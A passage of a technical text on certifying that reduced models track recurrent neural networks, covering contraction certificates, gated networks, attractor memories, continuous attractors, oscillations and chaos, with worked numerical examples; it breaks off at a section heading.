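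These grids grow as steeply with the number of variables as those in the last section. Girard (2013), in *Symbolic Control of Incrementally Stable Systems*, reduces the number of states by using a fine grid only where the controller has to switch quickly. For an electrical power converter, this cut the model from 936,000 states to 6,000 at the same precision of 0.05. A model of heating in four rooms still needed 232,000 states.

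He also describes a model without a grid, whose states are the last N inputs. In an incrementally stable system, the effect of anything earlier fades, so these inputs approximately determine the current state. Suppose the one-unit network receives only the inputs −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and N is 5. There are 243 possible input sequences, and for each one the model outputs the state that the network would reach from 0. The actual state five steps ago was at most 0.844 from 0, so the output is wrong by at most 0.844 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.026.

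The number of states in this kind of model depends on the number of inputs and the rate of forgetting, not on the number of units. For a five-variable model of road traffic with three settings of the traffic lights, Girard reports 59,000 states for a precision of 0.1 and 4.8 million for 0.001. A contracting network of 100 units with a few possible input pulses could have an equally small model. That model would be only a table of responses, so it would be unhelpful as an explanation, but it would be enough for checking a safety property.

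### Dropping variables

A reduced model used to explain a network usually keeps a few coordinates and ignores the rest. In *Approximate reduction of dynamic systems*, Tabuada, Ames and colleagues (2008) give conditions that justify this for differential equations without external inputs. They split the state into kept coordinates y and dropped coordinates z, then set z to zero in the equation for y to get the reduced model.

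The idea is to treat z as an input to the kept part. The kept part of the full system and the reduced model are then two copies of the same system, one with the true z(t) as input and the other with 0. The theorem assumes that the dropped coordinates stay bounded and that bounded differences in the kept part's input produce bounded differences in its state. Under these assumptions, the kept coordinates of the full system stay within a fixed distance of the reduced model for all time. The second assumption is weaker than incremental stability because the differences don't have to decay to zero.

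For a discrete-time network, our inequality gives an explicit bound. Suppose the kept part y contracts at rate λ, a change in the discarded coordinates z alters the next y by at most L times the size of the change, and the size of z never exceeds r. Then the mismatch is at most Lr, and the gap is at most Lr/(1 − λ). This bound is useful only if the discarded coordinates stay small or have little influence.

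Tabuada and colleagues give the example of a ball that slides with friction inside a rotating hoop. The reduced model keeps the ball's angular velocity and drops its angle, so the velocity decays. This reduction cannot be exact, because the angle determines the pull of gravity along the hoop. They plot both systems for hoops of radius 5 to 40 and observe that the two agree better as the radius grows. We can also bound the gap. With mass and friction set to 1, as in the plots, the neglected term never exceeds about 9.8 divided by the radius, and the velocity equation contracts at rate 1. The gap is therefore at most about 1.96 for a radius of 5 and 0.245 for a radius of 40.

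They also point out that standard model reduction in engineering usually minimises the squared error added up over time. Like an average error, this total can be small even if a trajectory briefly enters an unsafe set.

### Certifying the rate for a trained network

The simplest test uses the size of the weights. For a network h(t+1) = tanh(Wh(t) + Bu(t)), the slope of tanh is at most 1, so one step multiplies the difference between two hidden states by at most ‖W‖, the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. If ‖W‖ is below 1, it can serve as λ.

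This test rejects many networks that do contract. For example, if a two-unit network's only recurrent connection is a weight of 2 from the second unit to the first, then ‖W‖ is 2, yet the network forgets its starting state completely after two steps. Counting differences in the second unit four times as heavily as differences in the first gives λ = 0.5.

Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, show how software can search for a suitable distance. Let Δh be the difference between two states and Δr the difference between their successors under the same input. The software looks for a positive definite matrix P, which defines the distance √(ΔhᵀPΔh), and a diagonal matrix Q with positive entries, such that

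ΔrᵀPΔr + 2ΔrᵀQ(WΔh − Δr) ≤ λ² ΔhᵀPΔh

for all vectors Δh and Δr. The slope of tanh always lies between 0 and 1, so each component of Δr has the same sign as the corresponding component of WΔh and is no larger. The second term on the left therefore can't be negative for differences that the network really produces. Removing it leaves the contraction inequality for the distance defined by P.

For a fixed λ, this is a matrix inequality that semidefinite programming can solve. For a network with 100 units, it has 200 rows and about 5,000 unknowns, compared with about five million rows for the sum-of-squares search in the last section. The condition doesn't involve the input, so one solution covers every input sequence. Gokhale and colleagues give a corresponding condition for networks with the weights outside the activation function. Applied to our one-unit example, it gives exactly λ = 0.5.

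They also compare this with conditions that assume only that slopes lie between −1 and 1. In discrete time, those conditions amount to finding separate weights for the units, as in the two-unit example above, and *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) proves the same equivalence. The difference is easiest to see in continuous time, where the network dx/dt = −x + tanh(−5x + u) contracts at rate 1 because the negative feedback only pulls trajectories together. A test that allowed slopes of −1 would also have to cover positive feedback of strength 5, so it would reject the network.

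It also matters whether time is discrete or continuous. The discrete-time network x(t+1) = tanh(−5x(t)) has the same weight but overshoots at every step and ends up alternating between about 1 and −1. Gokhale and colleagues prove that any weights satisfying one of their discrete-time conditions also satisfy the corresponding continuous-time one. The converse is false, so a certificate for a continuous-time network doesn't necessarily apply to a simulation of it with large time steps.

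### Gated networks

Most recurrent networks in machine learning have gates, which control how much of the old state is kept. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the next state is a weighted average zx + (1 − z)r of the old state x and a new value r between −1 and 1. The gate z depends on the state and the input, and a second gate f scales the old state inside the formula for r. If all states start between −1 and 1, they stay there.

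Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, give a condition on the weights that guarantees incremental input-to-state stability when the inputs also lie between −1 and 1. We can recover it by asking how two copies with the same input can differ after one step. The gate preserves part of the old difference, the new values r may differ, and the two gates may themselves have different settings. Adding the worst cases gives

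λ = z_max + (1 − z_max) a + b,
a = ‖U_r‖ (f_max + ¼‖U_f‖),  b = ¼‖U_z‖ (1 + r_max).

Here z_max, f_max and r_max are upper limits on the gates z and f and on the size of r, computed from the weights. U_r, U_f and U_z are the weights from the state to r, f and z, ‖·‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit, and ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. The paper's condition requires a < 1, and in that case it is equivalent to λ < 1.

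The paper warns that these conditions can be very conservative. A one-unit GRU in which r = tanh(u) and z is the sigmoid of x + u fails the test, even though it contracts for states and inputs between −1 and 1. The formula gives λ = 0.88 + 0.44 = 1.32, but the actual slope of the update never exceeds 0.97 in that range. The formula overestimates the slope because it adds the largest possible gate value to the largest possible effect of a change in the gate. These can't occur together, because the sigmoid is nearly flat where the gate is close to 1.

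Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) keep two state vectors, a memory cell and an output. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (Bonassi, Farina and colleagues, 2021) gives two inequalities for LSTMs that together are equivalent to requiring a certain two-by-two matrix to have eigenvalues smaller than 1 in magnitude. The matrix bounds how much a difference in the cell or the output contributes to each of them at the next step. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes an earlier LSTM stability condition by first iteratively computing a smaller invariant region. The worst-case gates are less extreme on a smaller region, so more networks satisfy the condition.

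If an already trained network fails such a test, it may still forget its starting state, and one can try again with a tighter invariant region or a distance that varies from one state to another. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) is about constructing and formally verifying such distances. Its survey of related work includes methods that train a neural network to represent the distance and search for counterexamples, much like the learner and checker in the last section.

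If the architecture can still be chosen, an easier option is to use one that provably contracts. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) does this by replacing the GRU's update. For a trained network of this type with 128 state variables, the paper reports a measured rate that averaged −2.18 over 26,888 time steps from eight validation trajectories, with a worst case of −2.16. A negative rate means that nearby states converge. The rate varied little along those trajectories, but only the paper's theoretical bound covers states that they didn't visit.

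### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Recurrent equilibrium networks, introduced by Revay, Wang and Manchester, contract by construction. Such a network combines a linear system with a set of activation functions:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B₁ w(t) + B₂ u(t) + b,
w(t) = σ(C₁ x(t) + D₁₁ w(t) + D₁₂ u(t) + c).

Here σ is an activation function, such as tanh, with slopes between 0 and 1. The vector w appears on both sides of the second equation, so each step requires solving for it, hence the word "equilibrium". A matrix inequality similar to the one above guarantees both a unique solution and contraction at a chosen rate.

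Revay and colleagues found a formula that turns any list of numbers into weights that satisfy this inequality, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the numbers without checking the inequality during training. The formula also produces the matrix P that defines the distance. A network trained this way therefore has a known λ and a known distance in which it applies.

*State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (Shakib, 2025) uses P to shrink such networks. The method chooses a matrix V with few columns and represents the state x as Vx̂, where x̂ is a much shorter vector. After each step, it projects the new state back onto the space that V spans, perpendicularly as measured by the distance P defines. A perpendicular projection never increases distances, so the smaller network contracts at the same rate as the original.

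This theorem guarantees that the reduction preserves contraction, but it doesn't bound the gap between the two networks' outputs. It holds for any V with linearly independent columns, even a single column chosen at random, which gives a one-variable network that may behave nothing like the original. To choose a good V, Shakib's algorithm reduces the error in the linear part of the network, measured separately from the activation functions. The paper leaves the relation between this error and the output error to future work.

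The evidence for accuracy comes from simulations of a randomly generated network with 100 state variables and 100 activation functions. When the network was reduced to ten state variables, the output error was less than a tenth of the output for the random input shown. Over ten random input sequences of 1,000 steps, the average error was typically a few per cent, though it didn't fall consistently as the number of state variables grew. The reduced network takes less computation to run, but it keeps all 100 activation functions, so it isn't much easier to understand.

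The inequality from this section could supply the missing bound. When the original state x equals Vx̂, the activation functions give the same values for both, so the one-step mismatch is exactly the part of the next state that the projection removes. Let η be the largest size of that part, in the distance defined by P, over the states that the reduced network can reach under bounded inputs. If the gap between x and Vx̂ starts below η/(1 − λ), it stays below it, and applying the output map then gives a bound on the outputs. Shakib doesn't compute η, but notes that earlier methods for simpler continuous-time networks provide error bounds.

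### The cost in memory

Contraction rules out some of the behaviour that people most want to explain. Under a constant input, a contracting network can't have two fixed points, because the distance between them would have to shrink while both stayed where they were. Bonassi and colleagues describe this as an advantage for models of industrial processes, because predictions don't depend for long on a starting state that nobody can observe. But a contracting network also can't store a bit indefinitely. Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory doesn't contract over its whole state space under any choice of distance, and neither does the one-unit network tanh(2h + u), which has two attractors.

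A contracting network can retain information about its starting state for a limited time, but the longer it can do so, the looser the bound. With λ = 0.5, two states that start 1 apart are within 0.01 of each other after seven steps, and the bound is twice the one-step mismatch. With λ = 0.99, getting that close can take 459 steps, and the bound is 100 times the mismatch. To guarantee a precision of 0.05 in that case, the reduced model would have to be accurate to 0.0005 at every step.

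## Networks with several attractors

As the last section showed, a network that stores a bit can't contract over its whole state space. The same is true of the other networks that fixed-point analysis describes best, because their tasks also require them to preserve differences between states. Two copies of a counter that start at 3 and 4 and receive the same pulses stay 1 apart forever, and two copies of an oscillator that start at different phases stay out of phase. These networks are therefore not incrementally stable, so neither the bound η/(1 − λ) nor the finite-grid theorem of Pola and colleagues applies to them over their whole state space. But one can still prove a relation on part of the state space, over a limited time, or for a coarser output.

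### Why one relation can't cover the whole memory

Consider the network and piecewise-linear model

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) + u(t),  z(t+1) = clip(2z(t)) + u(t),

where clip cuts a number off at −1 and 1, and each system outputs its state. The input now acts outside the tanh, so that it acts in the same way on both systems. Without input, these are the one-unit network and its cut-off version from the first section, with attractors at ±0.958 and ±1.

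Suppose the map from network states to model states is slightly wrong and pairs the network state 0.01 with the model state −0.01. The network then goes to 0.958 and the model to −1, so they end up about 1.96 apart. No relation that contains this pair can have a precision below that distance, which is no better than knowing that each system is at one attractor or the other. A smaller error, such as pairing 0.0001 with −0.0001, delays the separation but leaves the final distance the same.

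If there is no input and both systems start at the same state, the gap between them stays below 0.29, because both basin boundaries are at 0. With input, this bound can fail. Under a constant input of −0.1, the boundary moves to 0.103 in the network and 0.100 in the model, so if both start at 0.101, the network settles at −1.07 and the model at 0.9. Even a perfect map between the states would therefore not guarantee that the gap stays below 0.29.

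### One relation for each stored value

When both systems are restricted to states between 0.6 and 1.1, and inputs to between −0.1 and 0.1, the network's next state is between tanh(1.2) − 0.1 = 0.734 and tanh(2.2) + 0.1 = 1.076. The model's next state is between 0.9 and 1.1, because 2z is above 1 throughout the region and clip reduces it to 1. The region is therefore invariant for both systems.

For any two starting states in the region, the next states under the same input differ by 1 − tanh(2h), which is at most 1 − tanh(1.2), or about 0.166. The pairs of states in the region that are at most 0.167 apart therefore form an approximate bisimulation with precision 0.167. This is a case of the earlier bound with λ = 0, because within the region the model's next state does not depend on its current state. By symmetry, the same relation holds between −1.1 and −0.6.

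The gap also shrinks after the first step. The network's state is then at least 0.734, so the next gap is at most 0.101. Repeating the calculation lowers the bound to about 0.07.

These two relations cover storing a value, but a memory must also be able to change it. If we extend the regions to 3 and −3, we can allow pulses of size between 1.6 and 1.9. In both systems, a negative pulse moves every state in the upper region to the lower region in a single step, while a positive pulse leaves it in the upper region. The gap after a pulse is again at most 0.167, because the same pulse is added to both systems. The pairs from both regions therefore together form one relation, with precision 0.167, for every sequence of small inputs and strong pulses.

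Pulses of intermediate size break the relation. If both systems are at their upper attractors, a pulse of −1 takes the network to −0.042 and the model to exactly 0. Without further input, the network goes on to −0.958 while the model stays at 0.

### The undecided zone

We can enlarge the regions if we need only the sign of the stored value. With inputs no larger than 0.1, a state that starts at 0.11 or above stays in that range in both systems. The slowest case is a start at 0.11 with a constant input of −0.1, in which the network takes eight steps to reach 0.6 and the model takes six. The gap is therefore at most 0.167 from the ninth step on, but it can be larger before that. In the slowest case, the network is at 0.40 and the model at 0.74 after six steps.

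This covers some of the weaker pulses. When both systems are in the upper region, a pulse of −1.3 takes them to values between −0.47 and −0.3. Their signs agree from then on, and their values are close again after nine steps, if no other pulse arrives in the meantime.

The states between −0.11 and 0.11 form an undecided zone, where the reduced model's output shouldn't count as a prediction about the network. A reduced model used in a proof has to return "undecided" there or allow both outcomes.

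The same procedure applies to a larger network. For each attractor, one looks for a region that neither system can leave under small inputs and on which one of them contracts. One then computes a precision for that region and checks where each pulse sends it. Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory would need eight regions and has six possible pulses (two signs on each of three channels), so it would need 48 checks. If a pulse doesn't send a region directly into a certified region, one has to follow the set of possible states until it enters one. States the checks don't cover belong to the undecided zone.

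For piecewise-linear networks, the algorithm of Eisenmann and colleagues can help choose the regions. The basin boundary is the set of states that converge to a saddle, known as the saddle's stable manifold. Near the saddle, this set is flat, and the eigenvectors of the local linear rule determine it exactly. The algorithm samples points on it, runs them backwards in time into neighbouring linear regions, and fits a flat or curved piece to the points that arrive in each. It then repeats this from those linear regions.

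In a 15-variable network trained on a two-choice decision task, the two attractors were 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary. A 25-variable network trained on recordings from a nerve cell had a resting state 1.2 from the boundary and a repeating cycle, corresponding to spikes, that stayed at least 2.3 away from it. These distances measure how large a single displacement must be to cross the boundary, but not how much sustained input the memory withstands.

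The computed boundaries are not yet part of a proof. The algorithm works from sampled points and may miss regions that the boundary enters, or whole boundaries if the search for saddles was incomplete. It also assumes that each state has only one predecessor, which Eisenmann and colleagues encourage through a penalty during training. So one would use the computed boundary to propose regions and then check separately that those regions are invariant.

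### Finite-time bounds and one-sided models

In the undecided zone, we can still bound the gap for a few steps. Suppose that one step multiplies differences by at most L, that the one-step mismatch is at most η, and that the gap starts at d. After t steps it is at most

Lᵗ d + (Lᵗ − 1) η / (L − 1).

Here L is 2. Between −0.11 and 0.11, the mismatch is at most 0.0035 because tanh is almost linear near zero. For the pair 0.01 and −0.01, d is 0.02, so the bound after three steps is about 0.18. The actual gap without input is 0.16. The bound applies as long as at least one of the two systems stays in that range.

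Each additional step roughly doubles the bound, so a longer guarantee requires a much better model. For a precision of 0.1 over ten steps, the starting error and the mismatch together can be at most about 0.0001. A guarantee over so few steps can be enough when a network passes quickly through the zone on its way to a certified region.

Another option is a model that includes every possible outcome. *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (Zamani, Pola and colleagues, 2010) constructs finite models for systems in which differences between trajectories may grow, provided there is a known limit on how much they can grow in a given time. The model's states are grid points, and each has transitions to all grid points within a certain distance of its computed successor. That distance allows for the growth of differences and the rounding of inputs and states.

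We can apply this to the one-unit network without input, using multiples of 0.1 as grid points. A network state is at most 0.05 from the nearest grid point. One step at most doubles that difference, and rounding the result adds up to 0.05, so the model must allow moves to every grid point within 0.15 of the computed successor. From 0, it can move to −0.1, 0 or 0.1. From 0.1, the computed successor is 0.197, and the model can move to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. From every higher grid point up to 1, it can move only to a higher grid point or to one that is at least 0.8.

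We can use this finite model to prove that a network state close to 0.1 or any higher grid point never becomes negative, but not that it reaches the upper attractor, because the model may stay at 0.1 forever, which the network can't do. The model simulates the network with precision 0.05, but the network doesn't simulate the model. We lose this second direction without incremental stability. Zamani and colleagues prove a simulation in one direction, together with the alternating condition needed for designing controllers.

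One example is a vehicle that has to reach a target area while avoiding obstacles. The vehicle isn't incrementally stable, because two copies with the same steering commands but different starting directions drive apart. However, the distance between two copies grows by at most a factor of 1 + 1.267t in time t. A controller found with a time step of 0.3 and a precision of 0.2 completed the task.

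### Precision that varies over the state space

A fixed precision is badly suited to a system with a basin boundary, because an error that is harmless near an attractor can change the outcome near the boundary. In the one-unit example without input, suppose the starting error is at most 10 per cent of the state's distance from the boundary at 0. Both systems then start on the same side, and the gap between them always stays below 0.32, however close to the boundary they start. A fixed limit on the starting error does not guarantee this.

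*Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) studies approximate bisimulations between a system without inputs and a finite model. The conditions on transitions are the usual ones, but the user specifies how large the gap between two related states may be in each part of the state space.

One of their examples is x(t+1) = 2x(t) for all numbers from 1 upwards. No finite or infinite grid model can stay within a fixed distance of this system, because every difference doubles at each step. But a model with states 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and so on works if the permitted gap is one third of the model's state. The state 1.5 represents all numbers from 1 to 2, the state 3 those from 2 to 4, and so on. Each interval maps exactly onto the next, so the relation holds for ever.

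On a bounded range, varying the precision also reduces the number of states a model needs. For numbers from 1 to 16, a model with a fixed precision of 0.5 needs 32 states. If the precision coarsens from 0.5 at the low end to 3 at 13, eight states are enough.

Coppola and colleagues prove that a suitable finite model exists for any specified precision under two assumptions. First, the system must be incrementally uniformly bounded, meaning that the distance between two trajectories never exceeds a fixed increasing function of their starting distance that is zero at zero. Distances don't have to shrink, so a perfect counter meets this condition even though it isn't incrementally stable. Second, the states considered must form a closed, bounded set within the basin of a single stable fixed point. A variant of the theorem drops the fixed point and instead requires every trajectory to leave the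 set within a limited number of steps.

The proof divides the set into cells so that, away from the fixed point, a trajectory leaves its cell at every step and never returns. Each cell's error is its own size plus the error carried over from the cells leading into it. Trajectories get close to the fixed point within a limited number of steps, so errors accumulate only a limited number of times, and smaller cells make the total error as small as desired.

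A memory with two attractors fails the first assumption over its whole state space, because two states on either side of the boundary end up far apart however close they start. The theorem can still apply to one basin at a time, with a strip around the boundary removed. In the one-unit network without input, the states from 0.01 to 1 would qualify, even though differences between states near 0.01 almost double at each step at first. The theorem therefore extends the region-by-region approach to regions larger than those on which the network contracts. The approach still needs an undecided zone, and Coppola and colleagues leave unstable fixed points to future work.

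They also give an algorithm that clusters sampled transitions to choose the model's states, then looks for a region around each state that makes the relation hold. A solver searches for counterexamples, and the algorithm splits cells where no suitable region exists. All their experiments use two-variable systems with a single attractor. For a linear system from a textbook, the algorithm needed 171 states, compared with 400 for a uniform grid. In another comparison, an older method for varying precision produced smaller models than the new algorithm, with 491 states instead of 1,431 at the finest precision, but took 148 seconds instead of 93.

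One experiment, on the system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + 0.5x(t)² with x between −0.5 and 3, is presented as a case without incremental stability because two trajectories can move apart at first. Incremental stability allows that. The difference in x halves at every step, and the difference in y after t steps is at most 0.5ᵗ times the sum of the initial difference in y and 12 times the initial difference in x. The system is therefore incrementally stable on the tested range. The experiment still shows that the algorithm can work without a known function that proves stability.

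Applying the algorithm to a trained network would be difficult. Coppola and colleagues report that their solver usually works for problems with fewer than about six to eight variables and polynomials of degree below 4. The algorithm might work on a small piecewise-linear network.

### Memories along a line or a ring

Some networks store a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as an angle or a running total. The ideal mechanism is a continuous attractor, a line or ring of fixed points to which nearby states return. Smith and colleagues found an approximate version in a 128-unit network trained to add up one of two noisy input streams, depending on the context. In each context, the linearised system had one mode with an eigenvalue of 1, which preserved the total, while the other modes decayed rapidly. The line differed between the two contexts, so a proof of approximate bisimulation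 would need a separate relation for each.

A continuous attractor almost never survives a change in the weights. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − w x₂),  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − w x₁).

If w is exactly 1, every non-negative pair with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is a fixed point, and the difference x₁ − x₂ can store any value from −1 to 1. If the reduced model is this ideal memory and the network has w = 0.99, the network's stored difference decays at a rate of 0.01, so it drifts by at most 0.01 per unit of time. The gap to the model is at most 0.1 after 10 units of time, but a stored value of 1 eventually decays to 0. The bound η/c from the last section gives 0.01/0.01 = 1, which holds for all time but is too large to be useful. The network's sum x₁ + x₂ settles at 1.005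 instead of 1, so for this output the two systems stay within about 0.005 of each other forever.

Ságodi and colleagues show that if the states near a continuous attractor return to it quickly enough, a sufficiently small change to the equations leaves a slow manifold, a nearby line or ring along which the state drifts slowly. Trajectories on the manifold stay on it, except possibly at its ends, and other nearby trajectories still approach it. Their theorem doesn't establish how small the change must be for a particular network.

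Ságodi and colleagues also prove a kind of converse. If the drift along such a manifold never exceeds a speed s, some change to the equations, nowhere larger than s, stops the drift and produces a continuous attractor. This ideal memory is then a reduced model with a mismatch of at most s. Because it neither shrinks nor amplifies stored differences, the errors add up, and the gap after time t is at most s × t. They state this bound for the average over starting states on the manifold, but it also holds for each one, since a state drifting no faster than s can't travel further than s × t.

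*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports maximum speeds of about 0.001 to 0.0001 for trained networks that had to remember a target's position. If these figures held over the whole manifold, an ideal memory would describe the networks to within 0.1 for 100 to 1,000 units of time. The speeds were measured numerically, so a proof would also need to bound the speed between the measured points.

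The long-term outcome depends on where the drift leads. When Ságodi and colleagues made small random changes to the weights of a six-neuron model of a fly's sense of direction, its ring collapsed to between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points. They also trained networks of 64, 128 and 256 units to remember angles. Most of these networks had a ring of alternating stable fixed points and saddles, and a few had slow cycles instead. Networks with different numbers of fixed points could perform equally well over the 256 steps used in training but differ greatly after that.

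For a ring with N evenly spaced stable points and saddles halfway between them, a stored angle can drift by at most π/N. With eight stable points, the limit is 22.5 degrees, so without input the ideal memory remains a valid model at that precision indefinitely. On a slow cycle, the angle keeps moving and the error eventually reaches π, the largest possible. A better reduced model for the ring would include its fixed points. The region-by-region procedure then applies again, with undecided zones around the saddles.

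Counters that add up pulses along a line have a similar problem. If the network adds 0.99 per pulse and the model adds 1, their totals differ by 0.5 after 50 pulses. If the output is the total rounded to the nearest whole number, the two outputs agree exactly for the first 49 pulses. A counter with a separate attractor for each number can correct such errors after every pulse, up to its highest number.

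### Oscillations

An oscillating network in continuous time typically settles into a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts nearby states. As these states approach the loop, they keep their differences in phase, the position along it. If the reduced model's period is wrong by 1 per cent, the model and the network are half a cycle apart after 50 cycles. For a sine wave between −1 and 1, the gap between their outputs can then reach 2. This error can arise with Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave generator, because a linear model can reproduce the mechanism of an oscillation and still have a slightly different frequency.

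A pointwise bound is therefore possible only for a limited time, unless the two periods are identical or a shared rhythmic input keeps both systems in step. If the amplitude changes in nearly the same way at every phase, we can still use it as the output and pair states without regard to phase. The resulting precision can hold indefinitely, and it is enough to prove that the oscillation never exceeds a given size. We can also compare the two states once per cycle, when each crosses a chosen surface. For an attracting cycle, the map from one crossing to the next contracts near the cycle, so the bound from the last section applies to it. This bounds the shape of the oscillation but not the timing of the crossings.

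In discrete time, a cycle can consist of a fixed number of states, such as the 38 in the spiking cycle that Eisenmann and colleagues found. If such a cycle attracts nearby states, its phase can't drift, because two copies that start near different points of the cycle stay the same number of steps apart. If the reduced model also has a 38-step cycle with similar states, one can certify a region around each point and check that each region maps into the next. A model with a 39-step cycle would be one step behind after a single round.

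### Chaos

In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially on average but remain in a bounded region. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) gives the example of a randomly connected recurrent network with large gain (strong amplification of its activity). The instability affects trajectories throughout the attractor, whereas in a memory with two attractors it is confined to a zone around the boundary between their basins.

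The map x(t+1) = 1 − 2|x(t)|, for example, keeps every state between −1 and 1 in that range but doubles small differences at almost every step. If a model has a mismatch of 0.001 per step and starts at the same state, the finite-time bound stays below 0.1 for six steps. Keeping it below 0.1 for 16 steps would require a mismatch below about 0.0000015. For any positive mismatch, the bound eventually grows too large to be useful.

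For some chaotic maps without inputs, every trajectory of one system provably has a trajectory of the other that stays close to it forever. This is called shadowing. Like any relation that lets us choose each state's partner, shadowing supports claims about the set of all possible outputs, but not predictions from a given state.

A safety property may still carry over if it depends only on an invariant region. If the model maps a region into its own interior with a margin greater than the mismatch, the network can't leave the region either, however much the trajectories differ. A small mismatch doesn't guarantee similar long-run averages, such as the fraction of time that an output is positive. In the logistic map x(t+1) = r x(t)(1 − x(t)), for example, arbitrarily small changes in r can replace chaotic behaviour with a short stable cycle.

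Eisenmann and colleagues' method can sometimes establish that a piecewise-linear network is chaotic, in which case an investigator would have reason not to look for a long-run pointwise bound. The method searches for a point where a saddle's stable manifold crosses its unstable manifold, the set of states that lead back to the saddle when run backwards in time. Such a crossing implies chaos. The same dynamics can fold the manifolds into fractal shapes that the algorithm can't represent as flat or curved pieces, so it may find the crossing but be unable to map the basin boundaries.

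## Adding a bounded disturbance to a piecewise-linear model

The proofs in the last section showed that a network's trajectory stays close to the reduced model's. A safety proof needs only the weaker condition that the model can reproduce every trajectory of the network. We can always ensure this by adding an unknown term to the model that is large enough to cover its errors. This doesn't require incremental stability, so it also works across a basin boundary.

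### Moving the error into the model

Suppose that the network F and the reduced model F̂ have the same state variables, and that their one-step mismatch is at most η on a region X. The disturbed reduced model is

g(t+1) = F̂(g(t), u(t)) + w(t),  |w(t)| ≤ η,

where w can take any allowed value at each step. Pair every network state in X with the identical model state. When the network moves from h to F(h, u), the model can move to the same state by taking w = F(h, u) − F̂(h, u), which is within the limit. The two states are therefore identical again after the step. The identity is an exact simulation of the network by the disturbed model, with precision 0, and the proof makes no assumption about whether differences shrink or grow.

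Abate distinguishes two ways to account for an abstraction's error. One is to tighten the requirement, as we did earlier by proving properties with a margin of ε. The other is to include the error in the model as extra behaviour, which is the role of the disturbance w. The margin must cover the largest gap that ever builds up between the two systems, whereas w must cover only the error of a single step. Errors still build up in the second approach, but they do so by enlarging the set of states the model can reach, and an attractor can shrink that set again.

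The bound η has to hold at every state the network reaches, and we can check this using the disturbed model. As long as the network is in X, its next state is one of the model's possible next states, so if the model can't leave X, neither can the network.

A disturbed model can be sound without explaining anything about the network. For example, the model g(t+1) = w(t) with |w(t)| ≤ 1 simulates every one-unit network of the form h(t+1) = tanh(ah(t) + bu(t)), whatever its weights. The rest of the model accounts for more of the network's behaviour when the disturbance is smaller.

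### How much input the memory withstands

We now ask how large the inputs u(t) can be before they erase a stored +1 in the last section's network, h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) + u(t), and its clipped model, z(t+1) = clip(2z(t)) + u(t).

In the clipped model without a disturbance, the memory survives every input u with |u| ≤ 0.5, because any state of at least 0.5 goes to 1 + u, which is again at least 0.5. The network, however, loses the memory under a constant input of −0.4. Its state falls from 0.958 to 0.558, 0.406, 0.271 and 0.094, and reaches −0.215 at the fifth step.

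The input acts in the same way on both systems, so the mismatch is |clip(2h) − tanh(2h)|. Its maximum is 1 − tanh(1), or 0.238, at h = 0.5, where clipping begins. The disturbed model is therefore z(t+1) = clip(2z(t)) + u(t) + w(t), with w between −0.238 and 0.238. In the worst case, u and w are both negative, and the set of states from 0.5 upwards remains invariant as long as their magnitudes sum to at most 0.5. The proof therefore covers inputs of magnitude up to 0.261.

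The true limit is 0.266. The network's next state increases with both its current state and the input, so a constant negative input is the worst case, and the upper fixed point disappears when that input falls below −0.266. The proof's bound is close to this limit because the mismatch happens to be largest at 0.5, near 0.441, the state at which the fixed point disappears.

A single bound on w for all states works less well for other questions, such as whether a positive state stays positive. For inputs up to 0.1 and w up to 0.238, the disturbed model guarantees this only for states that start at 0.338 or above. But the mismatch is only 0.0035 at a state of 0.11. If we split the positive states at 0.11, 0.185, 0.43 and 0.5 and give each region its own bound on w, the guarantee holds from 0.104 upwards. The network's boundary under a constant input of −0.1 is at 0.103. For the states in between,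 the disturbed model allows both outcomes.

We can also improve the model itself by replacing 2z with z + 0.266 between 0.42 and 0.47, where the new line has nearly the same slope as the network. The mismatch there falls below 0.001, and the proof then covers inputs up to 0.265. The new line doesn't meet its neighbours at 0.42 and 0.47, so the model is discontinuous at those points, but the simulation argument doesn't require continuity.

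### When the model has fewer variables

If the model keeps only some coordinates, its state no longer determines the network's, so the disturbance must also cover the effect of the discarded coordinates. Let y be the kept coordinates and k the discarded ones. As in the contracting case, the discarded coordinates change the next y by at most Lr, where L limits how strongly k affects it and r limits the size of k. If the model is off by at most η when k = 0, a disturbance of η + Lr is enough. The relation pairs a network state (y, k) with the model state y whenever |k| ≤ r. It is a simulation only if k stays within r, which needs a separate proof. If the output also depends on k, the simulation becomes approximate, with a precision equal to the largest effect k can have on the output.

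For example, let us add a second unit to the memory:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) + 0.1 k(t) + u(t),  k(t+1) = 0.5 k(t) + 0.2 tanh(h(t)).

If k starts between −0.4 and 0.4, it stays there, because 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4. Its effect on h is therefore at most 0.04. The one-variable clipped model needs a disturbance of 0.238 + 0.04 = 0.278, and the proof covers inputs up to 0.221.

The two-unit network actually withstands inputs up to 0.283 when it starts from rest with +1 stored. The second unit takes the same sign as the first and so supports the memory, but the bound is calculated as if it opposed the memory. One could guarantee more of this tolerance by also proving that k stays positive while h is positive. In general, the more one proves about the discarded coordinates, the smaller the disturbance can be.

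This argument assumes less than the one for dropping variables in a contracting network. It requires only that the discarded part stay within known limits. The kept part doesn't have to contract, so it can have several attractors.

### Certifying the mismatch

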